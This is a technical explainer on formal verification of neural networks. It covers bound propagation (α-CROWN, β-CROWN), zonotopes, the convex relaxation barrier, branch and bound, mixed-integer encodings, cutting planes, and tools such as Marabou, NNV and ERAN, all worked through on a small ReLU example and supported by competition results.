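On the small network, the upper bound is 1 − α for α up to 0.25 and 3α beyond that. Starting at α = 0 with a step length of 0.05, gradient descent reaches α = 0.25 in five steps.

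This is projected gradient descent, as in a PGD attack, but getting stuck is less harmful here because the bound is still valid, though looser than necessary. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a correct lower line, so the verifier can stop at any time without losing soundness.

The optimisation can get stuck because the problem is not convex for deep networks. LeCates and Wu ran two implementations of α-CROWN with the same number of steps and the same learning rate, and the two produced noticeably different bounds on some ACAS Xu queries.

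The best slopes for an upper bound are often not the best ones for a lower bound, so LeCates and Wu optimise the two separately. They also optimise the slopes that determine the bounds on hidden neurons. Gradient descent sometimes loosens one of these hidden bounds because that improves the output bound, which may make more neurons unstable. To prevent this, their tool always uses the tightest hidden bounds it has found so far.

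### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes a set of values as a centre plus several terms that vary independently. The usual method bounds an unstable ReLU between parallel upper and lower lines of slope u/(u − l), and adds a new variable e between −1 and 1 for the position between them.

On the small network, relu(x) becomes 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₁, and relu(x − 0.5) becomes 0.25x + 0.0625 + 0.1875e₂. Subtracting twice the second expression from the first removes x and leaves

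f = 0.125 + 0.25e₁ − 0.375e₂

This lies between −0.5 and 0.75. The zonotope's slope for relu(x − 0.5) happens to be 0.25, the same value α-CROWN finds by optimisation.

| Method | Lower bound on f | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 | 1 |
| CROWN/DeepPoly with the area rule | −1 | 1 |
| Zonotope | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| α-CROWN | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| True range | 0 | 0.5 |

Zonotopes beat DeepPoly here, but DeepPoly usually does better. *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)*, from the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich, compares the two on a convolutional MNIST network with about 48,000 units. For ε = 0.3, its zonotope analysis proves robustness for 37% of the images and takes 17 seconds per image, while DeepPoly proves it for 43% and takes 88 seconds per image. For ε = 0.2, zonotopes prove slightly more, 79% against 78%. The verifiers CORA and PyRAT, which both entered the 2025 competition,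 also use zonotopes.

### The convex relaxation barrier

No method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex shape can improve on the bound of 0.75 for the small network. The tightest such shape around the graph of an unstable ReLU is a triangle, bounded above by the upper line and below by the lines 0 and z. At x = 0.5, the triangle for relu(x) contains the value 0.75 and the triangle for relu(x − 0.5) contains 0, so together they allow f = 0.75.

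In 2019 it was unclear how much this mattered in practice, because verifiers often gave loose bounds and better algorithms for the triangles might have fixed that. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that existing methods based on linear relaxations all belong to one framework and cannot do better than its optimum. They also proved that the corresponding dual methods, which approach the optimum from the other side, have the same limit.

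They then computed the optimum itself. For the triangles, this is a linear program, which maximises or minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, and standard solvers can solve it exactly. But each limit of each hidden neuron needed a separate program, and the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster with 1,000 nodes.

The table gives some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure is a share of test images and includes the misclassified ones. The exact method is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which does not relax the ReLUs and had a time limit of one hour.

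| Training | ε | Not robust, according to a PGD attack | Not proved by MILP | Not proved by the optimal triangle relaxation | Not proved by a fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.03 | 4.17% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On a relaxed bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

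In the third row, the optimal relaxation proves the property for about 10 percentage points more of the images than the fast one does. MILP proves it for a further 27 points, so for at least 27% of the images, the property holds but the optimal triangle relaxation cannot prove it. The results in the final row are much better because that network's training had already lowered a bound of this kind.

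Salman and colleagues also estimated the largest ε for which each image is robust. They did this for only ten images per data set because the optimal relaxation took so much computation. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the largest ε at which the relaxations could prove robustness was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest ε at which PGD found a counterexample. Some of this gap may exist because PGD missed counterexamples at smaller ε.

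### Getting past the barrier

The triangles ignore how the neurons relate to each other. In the small network, the inputs of the two ReLUs always differ by 0.5, so their outputs can differ by at most 0.5:

relu(x) ≤ relu(x − 0.5) + 0.5

Adding this constraint gives f ≤ 0.5 − relu(x − 0.5), so f is at most 0.5. This bound equals the true maximum of f, and it proves "f ≤ 0.6". Constraints that involve several neurons at once are called multi-neuron constraints. PRIMA, a method in ERAN, computes them for small groups of neurons.

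They help, but they don't close the gap for every network. The SRI Lab gives results for 1,000 MNIST images on a fully connected network with ordinary training, at ε = 0.026. The network classifies 960 correctly, and at most 842 of these can be robust. PRIMA proves 510, leaving 332 undecided. On a convolutional network with certified training, which lowers a computed bound on the worst-case loss, PRIMA proves 775 out of a possible 804, even though ε is larger, at 0.3.

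α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that cut away impossible combinations without excluding any real behaviour of the network. The constraint above is an example. Its developers explain in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) that their method GCP-CROWN handles general cutting planes within bound propagation. This keeps the computation on the graphics processor. By 2025, they had added another cutting-plane method, BICCOS.

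A verifier can also tighten the relaxation of a single neuron. The triangle uses only the limits on the weighted sum z, but the limits on the sum's individual terms contain more information. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses this information, and its fast algorithm proved more than the optimal triangle relaxation on networks from the ERAN collection. This would not help with the small network, where each ReLU depends on only one input and the triangle is already the best shape for a single neuron.

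Finally, a verifier can split the region or the states of the unstable neurons into cases and bound each case separately, which is how most complete verifiers work.

### ERAN

ERAN combines many of these methods in one tool. Its two basic analyses are DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, and DeepPoly, which has a faster version called GPUPoly. RefineZono and RefinePoly start from these analyses and tighten their results with linear programming and MILP. RefinePoly can also add PRIMA's multi-neuron constraints. By default, each solver call has a one-second limit, so a proof that succeeds on one computer may fail on a slower one.

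All of these analyses are incomplete by default. Setting the option "complete" to true makes ERAN complete by passing the bounds from the chosen analysis to a MILP solver, which handles the ReLUs exactly. The SRI Lab recommends this mode for ACAS Xu. Checking property φ2, which concerns a distant and much slower intruder, took 11.4 seconds on average across all 45 networks, and the slowest of the ten properties took 111 seconds.

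When ERAN cannot prove robustness, it searches for an adversarial example. It reports "Verified unsafe" if it finds one and "Failed" if it doesn't. "Failed" corresponds to "unknown" and doesn't mean that the network has failed.

Active development of ERAN has probably ended. Its last competition appears to have been VNN-COMP 2021, and the most recent publication in the SRI Lab's list is from 2022. The installation instructions specify Gurobi 9.1, an old version of the solver. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, considers ERAN superseded by MN-BaB, which combines ERAN's multi-neuron constraints with branch and bound. ERAN's code remains public, and Cordeiro and colleagues still listed it among the available verifiers in 2025, but a new project would be better served by a maintained tool unless it needs to reproduce earlier results.

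### α-CROWN in current verifiers

α-CROWN has become a component of larger verifiers. LeCates and Wu point out that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two tools in both the 2024 and 2025 competitions, rely on it. Both use auto_LiRPA, a Python library, to compute the bounds. α,β-CROWN needs new bounds every time it splits a problem into cases. For smaller networks, it can also pass α-CROWN's limits on the hidden neurons to a MILP solver. Tight limits make the solver's job easier because they leave fewer neurons unstable.

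Python is inconvenient for verifiers written in other languages, such as Marabou, a C++ program. LeCates and Wu therefore wrote Luna, the first C++ implementation of α-CROWN. They compared it with auto_LiRPA on the 11 of the 16 regular VNN-COMP 2025 benchmarks that Luna supports. Both tools took 20 optimisation steps and had a limit of 300 seconds per problem.

| On ordinary processors | Luna | auto_LiRPA |
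|---|---|---|
| Runs finished, out of 2,004 | 1,974 | 1,887 |
| Benchmarks with tighter average bounds (4 ties) | 5 | 2 |
| Average time on the CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 44.88 s | 136.59 s |
| Average time on the small safeNLP text classifiers | 0.47 s | 5.10 s |
| Start-up time | 0.53 s | about 4.8 s |

Most of Luna's speed advantage on safeNLP probably comes from shorter start-up time, which makes little difference when a verifier loads the library once and then computes thousands of bounds. Its advantage on CIFAR-100 is more relevant. On a GPU, both tools finished every run, and Luna was 1.5 to 3.8 times as fast as the other tool, depending on the benchmark.

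"Finished" only means that the tool returned bounds in time, and LeCates and Wu do not report how many properties each tool proved. Any differences in the average bounds are mostly small, so Luna alone would probably not prove many more properties. Luna also supports fewer types of layers and can adjust slopes for ReLUs but not yet for sigmoid units, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve. LeCates and Wu are now building Luna into a complete verifier such as Marabou, where faster bounds would leave more time for splitting the undecided cases.

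## How does a complete verifier settle the cases that bounds leave open?

On the small network, f(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5), the best upper bound from relaxing each neuron separately is 0.75, which leaves "f ≤ 0.6" undecided. A complete verifier can avoid relaxing relu(x) by treating the two signs of x as separate cases:

- If x ≤ 0, then relu(x) is 0. The input of the other unit is at most −0.5, so that unit is also 0, and f = 0.
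- If x ≥ 0, then relu(x) is simply x. The other unit is still unstable, and its lower line gives f ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5). With α = 0.5 the terms in x cancel, and the bound is 0.5.

Every x falls into one of these cases and both bounds are below 0.6, so one split proves the property.

The bound of 0.5 is too high to prove "f ≤ 0.4", so the verifier splits the case x ≥ 0 again, this time on relu(x − 0.5). For x between 0 and 0.5, no unstable neuron remains and the output is exactly x. The maximum of 0.5 at x = 0.5 is therefore a real output of the network, not an overestimate, and the verifier returns "violated" with the counterexample x = 0.5.

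### Branch and bound

This is branch and bound, the procedure at the core of α,β-CROWN:

1. Bound the output over the whole region, and stop if the bound proves the property.
2. Choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active (input at least 0) and one with it inactive (input at most 0).
3. Bound the output in each case and discard the cases in which the property holds.
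4. Return to step 2 with the remaining cases, until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

Splitting n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so the method depends on settling most of them early. α,β-CROWN processes many cases at once on a graphics processor.

For networks with few inputs, a complete verifier usually splits the input region instead of splitting on individual ReLUs. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs but only five inputs, and halving the range of one input can stabilise many neurons at once. On the small network, the two kinds of split are the same because the input to relu(x) is the network's input x.

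### The multiplier β

The cases were easy to work out by hand because each one was a shorter interval of x. In a deep network, a condition such as "neuron 57 in layer 4 is active" does not describe a box of inputs, and ordinary bound propagation only works with boxes. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this problem by adding the condition to the bound itself.

Suppose the verifier splits relu(x − 0.5) first. In the active case, relu(x − 0.5) equals x − 0.5, and the upper line of relu(x) gives

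f ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − 2(x − 0.5) = 1.5 − 1.5x

Over the original box, from −1 to 1, the maximum of this line is 3, far worse than the 0.75 before the split. The maximum is at x = −1, which doesn't belong to this case at all. But x − 0.5 is never negative in this case, so adding β(x − 0.5) to the right-hand side keeps the bound valid for any β ≥ 0:

f ≤ 1.5 − 1.5x + β(x − 0.5)

With β = 1.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75. For an inactive neuron, the sign of the β term is reversed. β-CROWN has one such multiplier for each split and improves the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient steps. Every permitted value of the multipliers and slopes gives a sound bound.

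Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed limits on the hidden neurons, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program that includes the split conditions. Earlier verifiers solved these linear programs with general-purpose solvers, which are hard to run on graphics processors.

The multipliers are also necessary for completeness. Some combinations of splits are impossible, such as relu(x) inactive and relu(x − 0.5) active, which would require x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. With both units fixed in these states, f would be 1 − 2x, and plain CROWN returns a bound of 3 over the original box. There is nothing left to split, so it can never close this case. Adding the two conditions with multipliers β₁ and β₂ = β₁ + 2 gives

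f ≤ 1 − 2x − β₁x + (β₁ + 2)(x − 0.5) = −β₁/2

As β₁ grows, the bound falls without limit. This shows that no input satisfies both conditions, so the verifier can discard the case. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks.

Even when stopped early, the method can prove more than the multi-neuron constraints in the previous section. β-CROWN proved robustness for 699 of a possible 842 images on the fully connected MNIST network where PRIMA proved it for 510.

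### Choosing the neuron

The verifier settled "f ≤ 0.6" in one split when it started with relu(x). If it starts with relu(x − 0.5) instead and keeps the original limits on the hidden neurons, both cases have an upper bound of 0.75, so both need another split. It then has to settle four cases, including the impossible one.

Testing a split on every neuron would take too long, so verifiers use quick estimates to choose which neuron to split. The BaBSR rule estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the top few candidates from such a ranking and computes the actual bounds for them before choosing one. On a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 100 properties, switching from BaBSR to FSB reduced β-CROWN's average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000, and its timeouts from six to three.

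### The mixed-integer encoding

Another way to handle the cases is to describe them all in one optimisation problem and pass it to a general solver. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, the encoding adds a variable y for the output and a binary variable d, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·d
- y ≤ z − l(1 − d)
- d is 0 or 1

With d = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z. With d = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Stable neurons need no binary variable.

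If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the largest possible y is u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line from the previous section. On the small network, this relaxed problem has a maximum of 0.75 at x = 0.5, where relu(x) has d = 0.75. Requiring each d to be 0 or 1 rules this out, and the maximum falls to 0.5.

Mixed-integer solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX also use branch and bound, but they split on the binary variables and usually compute their bounds with linear programming on CPUs. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that these solvers are usually slower than specialised verifiers but can quickly solve some problems on which the specialised verifiers time out, because they add strong cutting planes before splitting.

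### Borrowing the solver's cuts

Zhang and colleagues' method, GCP-CROWN, combines cutting planes with case splitting. CPLEX runs on the CPU with branching switched off and only generates cutting planes, while α,β-CROWN splits cases on the GPU and adds each new cut to its bounds as it arrives. A cut may connect neurons in any layers, as well as the binary variables. Because CPLEX derives the cuts for the original problem, they are valid in every case. Zhang and colleagues also changed the search order to handle easy cases first, leaving the hard ones until stronger cuts are available.

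The table shows results for the CIFAR-10 network mentioned above, with a limit of one hour per property.

| Method | Average time | Average number of cases | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound with linear programming (BaBSR) | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| Mixed-integer solver with limits from α-CROWN | 336 s | 8,523 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN | 4 s | 2,581 | 0% |

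Linear programming took over two seconds per case and β-CROWN about half a millisecond, although the hardware differed. The averages count each timeout as 3,600 seconds, so three timeouts account for 108 of the 118 seconds in β-CROWN's average. GCP-CROWN therefore helps mainly on the few hardest properties, and β-CROWN already settled most of the others quickly.

### Cuts from finished cases

For larger networks, mixed-integer solvers often fail to find useful cuts in time. On two sets of image classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters, GCP-CROWN with cuts from such a solver proved no more properties than β-CROWN. BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025), derives its cuts from the branch-and-bound search instead.

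Suppose the verifier has proved the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive safe. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, which gives the cut d₁ + d₃ ≥ 1. Unlike the solver's cuts, this one excludes some real behaviour of the network, but only behaviour that the verifier has already proved safe.

The cut is useless in the search that produced it. On the small network, closing the case "relu(x) inactive" gives d₁ ≥ 1, but the only other case already has relu(x) active. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten its cuts by dropping the splits that contributed least and checking whether the proof still works. If the split on neuron 3 is enough for the proof, the cut becomes d₃ ≥ 1, which also helps in cases where the verifier has not yet split neuron 3. BICCOS also begins with several shallow searches that split different neurons and share their cuts, and later continues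 only one of these searches.

On the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, BICCOS proved 125 and 140 properties, while β-CROWN proved 119 and 135. When a team with some of the same members later reran BICCOS, it proved 121 and 138, so its advantage on these networks is small and depends somewhat on the setup.

### Shrinking the region

β-CROWN could recompute the limits on all hidden neurons after each split, but this is so expensive that implementations usually keep the original ones. On the small network, this matters for lower bounds. In the case x ≥ 0, the original limits on relu(x − 0.5) give f ≥ 0.5x − 0.5, which is at least −0.5 in that case. With limits recomputed for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, the upper line of relu(x − 0.5) becomes 0.5x, and the bound becomes f ≥ x − 2·0.5x = 0, the true minimum.

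*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), whose method became part of α,β-CROWN for the 2025 competition, updates the limits with less computation. It uses linear constraints that the verifier has already computed. Some come from split neurons and others from the output bound, which may prove the property in part of the region even when it doesn't prove it everywhere. With α = 0, for instance, the small network's first bound was f ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. This bound reaches 1, but it is at most 0.6 when x ≤ 0.2, so only 0.2 ≤ x ≤ 1 needs further work. In that interval relu(x) is stable, and a second pass with α = 0.5 gives a bound of 0.5, which proves f ≤ 0.6 without splitting a neuron. The slope α = 0.25 gave a better overall bound, 0.75, but would not have removed any of the region.

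The method has two versions. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest one that still contains every input allowed by a given constraint, then re-evaluates the stored linear bounds on the hidden neurons over the new box. In one example, this took 0.3 seconds per case, while a full recomputation took 10 seconds. Complete clipping applies the constraints directly to the bounds of selected neurons, without first enclosing the remaining region in a box. For a single constraint, the verifier needs to find only one multiplier, which it can do exactly by sorting a list of candidate values.

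| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Cases with relaxed clipping | Cases with complete clipping | Time, relaxed / complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 150 s / 169 s |
| lsnc (stability of neural controllers) | 142 million | 66 million | 5.3 million | 98 s / 84 s |
| nn4sys (networks in computer systems) | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,166 s / 2,846 s |

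The figures for relaxed clipping are for the variant that clips after each split. Complete clipping always needed the fewest cases, but on nn4sys it took more than twice as long, because the extra work on each case eliminated few additional cases. Clipping raised the number of properties proved from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu and did not change it on the other two benchmarks.

Clipping made more difference on harder problems. One task was to prove that a neural controller stabilises a two-dimensional quadrotor over a large range of states. α,β-CROWN timed out after three days without clipping, but with complete clipping it finished the proof in about 22 hours, after checking 1.1 billion cases. Combined with BICCOS, clipping also raised the number of proved properties from 121 to 131 on the CIFAR-100 classifiers and from 138 to 144 on TinyImageNet. Attacks had disproved all but 168 of the CIFAR-100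 properties and 157 of the TinyImageNet ones, so some remain undecided.

### Curved functions

A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so splitting it at 0 removes the need for a relaxation. Sigmoid, tanh and sine are curved, so the pieces still need a relaxation after a split, but two straight lines can enclose each shorter piece more tightly. The best place to split depends on the curve and on the bounds of its input. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, which computes good splitting points before verification by minimising the area between the lines, and stores them in a lookup table. GenBaB can also split the inputs of a multiplication, an operation found in Transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network).

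On a network with four layers of 100 sine units, GenBaB raised the share of proved properties from 4% to 60%. α,β-CROWN includes GenBaB but is still not complete for such networks, because no finite number of splits divides a curve into exactly straight pieces.

### Marabou and Reluplex

Marabou searches for an assignment of values to all the network's variables that meets every condition in the query, rather than bounding the output. This approach comes from satisfiability solving. Its predecessor, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear constraints. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and repeatedly moves any that are outside their limits back inside. If a variable is outside its limits and no other variable can compensate without leaving its own limits, the constraints contradict each other.

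Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. During the search, the pair may temporarily violate the ReLU rule, just as a variable may temporarily be outside its limits, and Reluplex repairs it later. On the small network, the query "f > 0.4" could go like this:

1. Start with x = 0 and both ReLU outputs at 0. Then f = 0, which is too small.
2. Raise the output of relu(x) to 0.5, so that f = 0.5. Now relu(x) has input 0 but output 0.5, which breaks the ReLU rule.
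3. Repair this by raising x to 0.5. The input of relu(x − 0.5) becomes 0, which matches its output of 0.

All conditions now hold, so the query is satisfiable with x = 0.5. Reluplex found the counterexample without splitting anything.

For the query "f > 0.6", the repairs fail. If relu(x) and x both rise to 0.7, the input of relu(x − 0.5) becomes 0.2, and correcting that ReLU's output to 0.2 lowers f to 0.3. Raising f again breaks another condition. When repairs keep failing, Reluplex splits a ReLU into an inactive case and an active case. With relu(x) inactive, f cannot be positive. With relu(x) active, splitting the other ReLU leaves f = x for x ≤ 0.5 or f = 1 − x for x ≥ 0.5, and neither can exceed 0.5. Simplex finds a contradiction in each case, so the query is unsatisfiable and "f ≤ 0.6" holds.

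Lazy splitting divides a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only when necessary. Listing every combination of ReLU states in advance would give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, for an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues report that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs.

Marabou kept lazy splitting but added other techniques. According to the developers' description in Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, it now combines abstract interpretation with a specialised convex optimisation procedure. Abstract interpretation computes bounds that show which neurons are stable and so don't need to be split. The optimisation procedure adds up how far the ReLU pairs are from satisfying their rule and tries to reduce the total to zero, whereas Reluplex repaired one pair at a time. Another algorithm, Split-and-Conquer,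 divides a query into parts and solves them in parallel.

Marabou now also supports convolutional and graph networks, and several curved functions in addition to ReLU. It runs on ordinary processors and can use Gurobi to speed up solving. This suits small networks better than large ones. In the 2024 competition, it proved 134 ACAS Xu properties, close to α,β-CROWN's 138, but none for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers.

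### NNV and star sets

NNV passes whole sets of inputs through the network as star sets. A star consists of a centre c, some directions v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints on the coefficients t₁ to tₘ. It contains every point

c + t₁v₁ + … + tₘvₘ

whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. Zonotopes are the special case in which the coefficients vary independently.

Passing a star through a weighted sum changes only the centre and the directions, and the result is exact. At an unstable ReLU, exact analysis splits the star in two. One part gains the constraint that the neuron's input is at least 0 and otherwise stays the same. The other gains the opposite constraint, and the neuron's value becomes 0.

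On the small network, the input is the star x = t with −1 ≤ t ≤ 1. The two ReLUs divide it into three:

| Constraint on t | Values of the two ReLUs | Output f |
|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ t ≤ 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0 ≤ t ≤ 0.5 | t and 0 | t |
| 0.5 ≤ t ≤ 1 | t and t − 0.5 | 1 − t |

No output exceeds 0.5, so "f ≤ 0.6" holds. For "f ≤ 0.4", adding the condition f > 0.4 leaves t between 0.4 and 0.5 in the second star and between 0.5 and 0.6 in the third. Since x = t, these are exactly the inputs that break the property. With the exact method, NNV can compute and plot the complete set of counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN and Marabou normally stop at one.

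The disadvantage is that the number of stars can double at every unstable neuron, and NNV may have to solve linear programs for each star to find out which neurons are unstable. It therefore has cheaper methods that keep a single star and enclose each unstable ReLU in a triangle, with a new coefficient for the neuron's output. In the 2025 competition, according to the description in Kaulen and colleagues, NNV usually proceeded in this order:

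1. Run the network on a fixed number of sample inputs and look for a counterexample.
2. Compute an over-approximation with a relaxed method, which saves time by solving fewer linear programs and accepting looser limits on some neurons.
3. If this doesn't prove the property, use a tighter over-approximation, in which a quick zonotope analysis first identifies neurons that are certainly stable.
4. If the property is still undecided, run the exact analysis where possible, until it finishes or time runs out.

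The team adjusted the starting point to the size of the network and its input. NNV also has a probabilistic mode for problems too large for these methods, which gives a weaker guarantee.

In the 2024 competition, NNV proved 70 ACAS Xu properties, about half as many as Marabou and α,β-CROWN each proved. Exact star sets evidently take a lot of computation to settle a single property, even on small networks.

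### When a complete verifier returns "unknown"

The guarantee behind these methods holds only if the network is piecewise linear, the arithmetic is exact, and the verifier has unlimited time and memory. Such a network has finitely many ReLUs, so splitting must end. Once every neuron is fixed, the remaining problem is linear and has an exact answer. In practice, a tool described as complete can still return "unknown" for several reasons.

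The most common reason for an "unknown" result is a timeout. BICCOS, for instance, returns "unknown" if any case is still open when time runs out, even if it has closed millions of others. Each closed case proves the property for its part of the region, but the standard verdict doesn't include partial results.

Curved functions can also keep a verifier from settling a case. If a property holds with some margin, enough splits may still prove it, but if the true maximum lies exactly on the limit, the bounds can get closer and closer to it without ever reaching it.

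Rounding causes a similar problem on ReLU networks. The property "f ≤ 0.5" holds for the small network with no margin. In exact arithmetic, the last cases give a bound of 0.5. A computer that rounds this bound up to 0.50000001 can neither prove the property nor find a counterexample, however long it runs.

Finally, users can switch completeness off, for example by requesting only an over-approximation from NNV.

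| | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NNV | ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Bound propagation with branch and bound, cutting planes and clipping; mixed-integer solver for some small networks | Constraint solving with lazy case splitting, convex optimisation and abstract interpretation | Layer-by-layer reachability with star sets | Abstract interpretation with zonotopes or linear bounds; optional mixed-integer solver |
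| Complete? | Yes, for piecewise-linear networks | Yes, for piecewise-linear networks | Only in exact mode, for piecewise-linear networks | Only in complete mode, for ReLU networks |
| Supported networks | Fully connected, convolutional, residual, recurrent, Transformer; ReLU and many curved functions | Fully connected, convolutional, residual, graph; ReLU and some curved functions | Fully connected, convolutional, segmentation, recurrent, neural differential equations, control systems | Fully connected, convolutional, residual; ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, max pooling |
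| Hardware | Mainly GPU, also CPU | CPU | CPU; GPU only for the probabilistic mode | CPU; GPU with GPUPoly |
| Output | Holds, violated with one counterexample, or unknown | Holds, violated with one counterexample, or unknown | Verdict and set of possible outputs; in exact mode, also all counterexamples | Holds, violated with one counterexample, or "Failed" (unknown) |

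## How large a network can be verified?

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. For two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it proved only 123 of 200 properties within the time limit. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. The number of unstable neurons matters more, and it depends on the input region, the training and the types of layers. In the worst case, even a small network can be too hard for every known method.

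### A logic problem written as a network

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always found the answer quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method. The proof translates one of these problems, 3-SAT, into a question about a network, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

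A 3-SAT formula consists of three-part clauses such as "a or b or not c". The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. The SAT ReLU problems in VNN-COMP encode such formulas as networks with one hidden layer and two outputs. Ladner and colleagues report that the hidden layer has one ReLU for each clause and two for each variable. The following construction has the same layout.

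Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or c", the unit relu(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 if all three variables are false, and 0 otherwise. For "not a or not b or c", the unit relu(a + b − c − 1) outputs 1 only if a and b are true and c is false. The first output subtracts both from 1:

y₁ = 1 − relu(1 − a − b − c) − relu(a + b − c − 1)

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, y₁ equals 1 exactly when both clauses are true. For example, with a = 1 and b = c = 0, both units output 0 and y₁ = 1. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the second clause is false and y₁ = 0.

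A network's inputs can also take values in between, and this would ruin the encoding. If every variable is 0.5, the three parts of any clause add up to 1.5, so no unit detects a false clause and y₁ is 1 even for a contradictory formula. The second output has to exclude such inputs. The small network from the previous sections, f(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5), does exactly this. For x between 0 and 1, it is 0 at both ends and positive everywhere else. The second output is therefore

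y₂ = f(a) + f(b) + f(c)

which is 0 only if every variable is 0 or 1.

The query is whether any inputs between 0 and 1 give y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. If the verifier returns "sat", the input it found solves the formula, and if it returns "unsat", the formula has no solution. A verifier that always finished quickly would solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Vorobyov and Ilyushin consider the problem at least as hard for networks with smooth functions such as sigmoid, but its exact difficulty is still unknown.

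NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. The competition has 100 SAT ReLU problems with 2 to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable, and allows about 100 seconds for each. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and three other tools settled all of them. NNV found solutions to all 50 satisfiable problems but could not prove any of the other 50 unsatisfiable. One solution is enough to show that a problem is satisfiable, but proving it unsatisfiable requires ruling out every combination of values, and there can be up to 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

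### Why most cases never come up

Branch and bound has the same exponential worst case, because k unstable neurons can produce 2ᵏ cases. Ten neurons can produce 1,024 cases, and 30 can produce about a billion. At half a millisecond per case, which was β-CROWN's speed on the CIFAR-10 classifier in the previous section, a billion cases would take about six days. The worst case for 50 unstable neurons would take about 18,000 years.

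Verifiers still handle networks with far more unstable neurons, because settling a case early also settles every case inside it. With 30 unstable neurons, settling one side of the first split removes 2²⁹ of the final cases, about 537 million. If every later split also leaves only one side open, the verifier finishes after 30 splits and 60 bounds. If splitting on ten neurons always makes the bounds tight enough to settle a case, the verifier has 1,024 cases to settle, whether the network has 30 unstable neurons or 3,000.

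Many combinations of neuron states are also impossible, as in the small network. Each ReLU in a first hidden layer divides the input space along a flat boundary, and n such boundaries in d dimensions create at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. With 50 ReLUs and five inputs, this is about 2.4 million pieces instead of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. With 50 or more inputs, all 2⁵⁰ can occur. This is one reason why the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, are easier to verify than image classifiers.

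Unstable neurons can make a problem harder even when the network computes exactly the same function. If a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, the neuron is stable and outputs z. One could replace it with

2 + relu(z − 2) − relu(2 − z)

which also equals z but contains two unstable neurons. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, uses this general idea to make old competition problems harder by destabilising stable neurons. Of the 120 problems in its 2026 set, which includes some unmodified ones, α,β-CROWN settled all 120, PyRAT 94 and NNV 57.

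### The size of the input region

A larger input region usually makes more neurons unstable. If each varying input can change by at most ε, a first-layer neuron's pre-activation changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights on those inputs.

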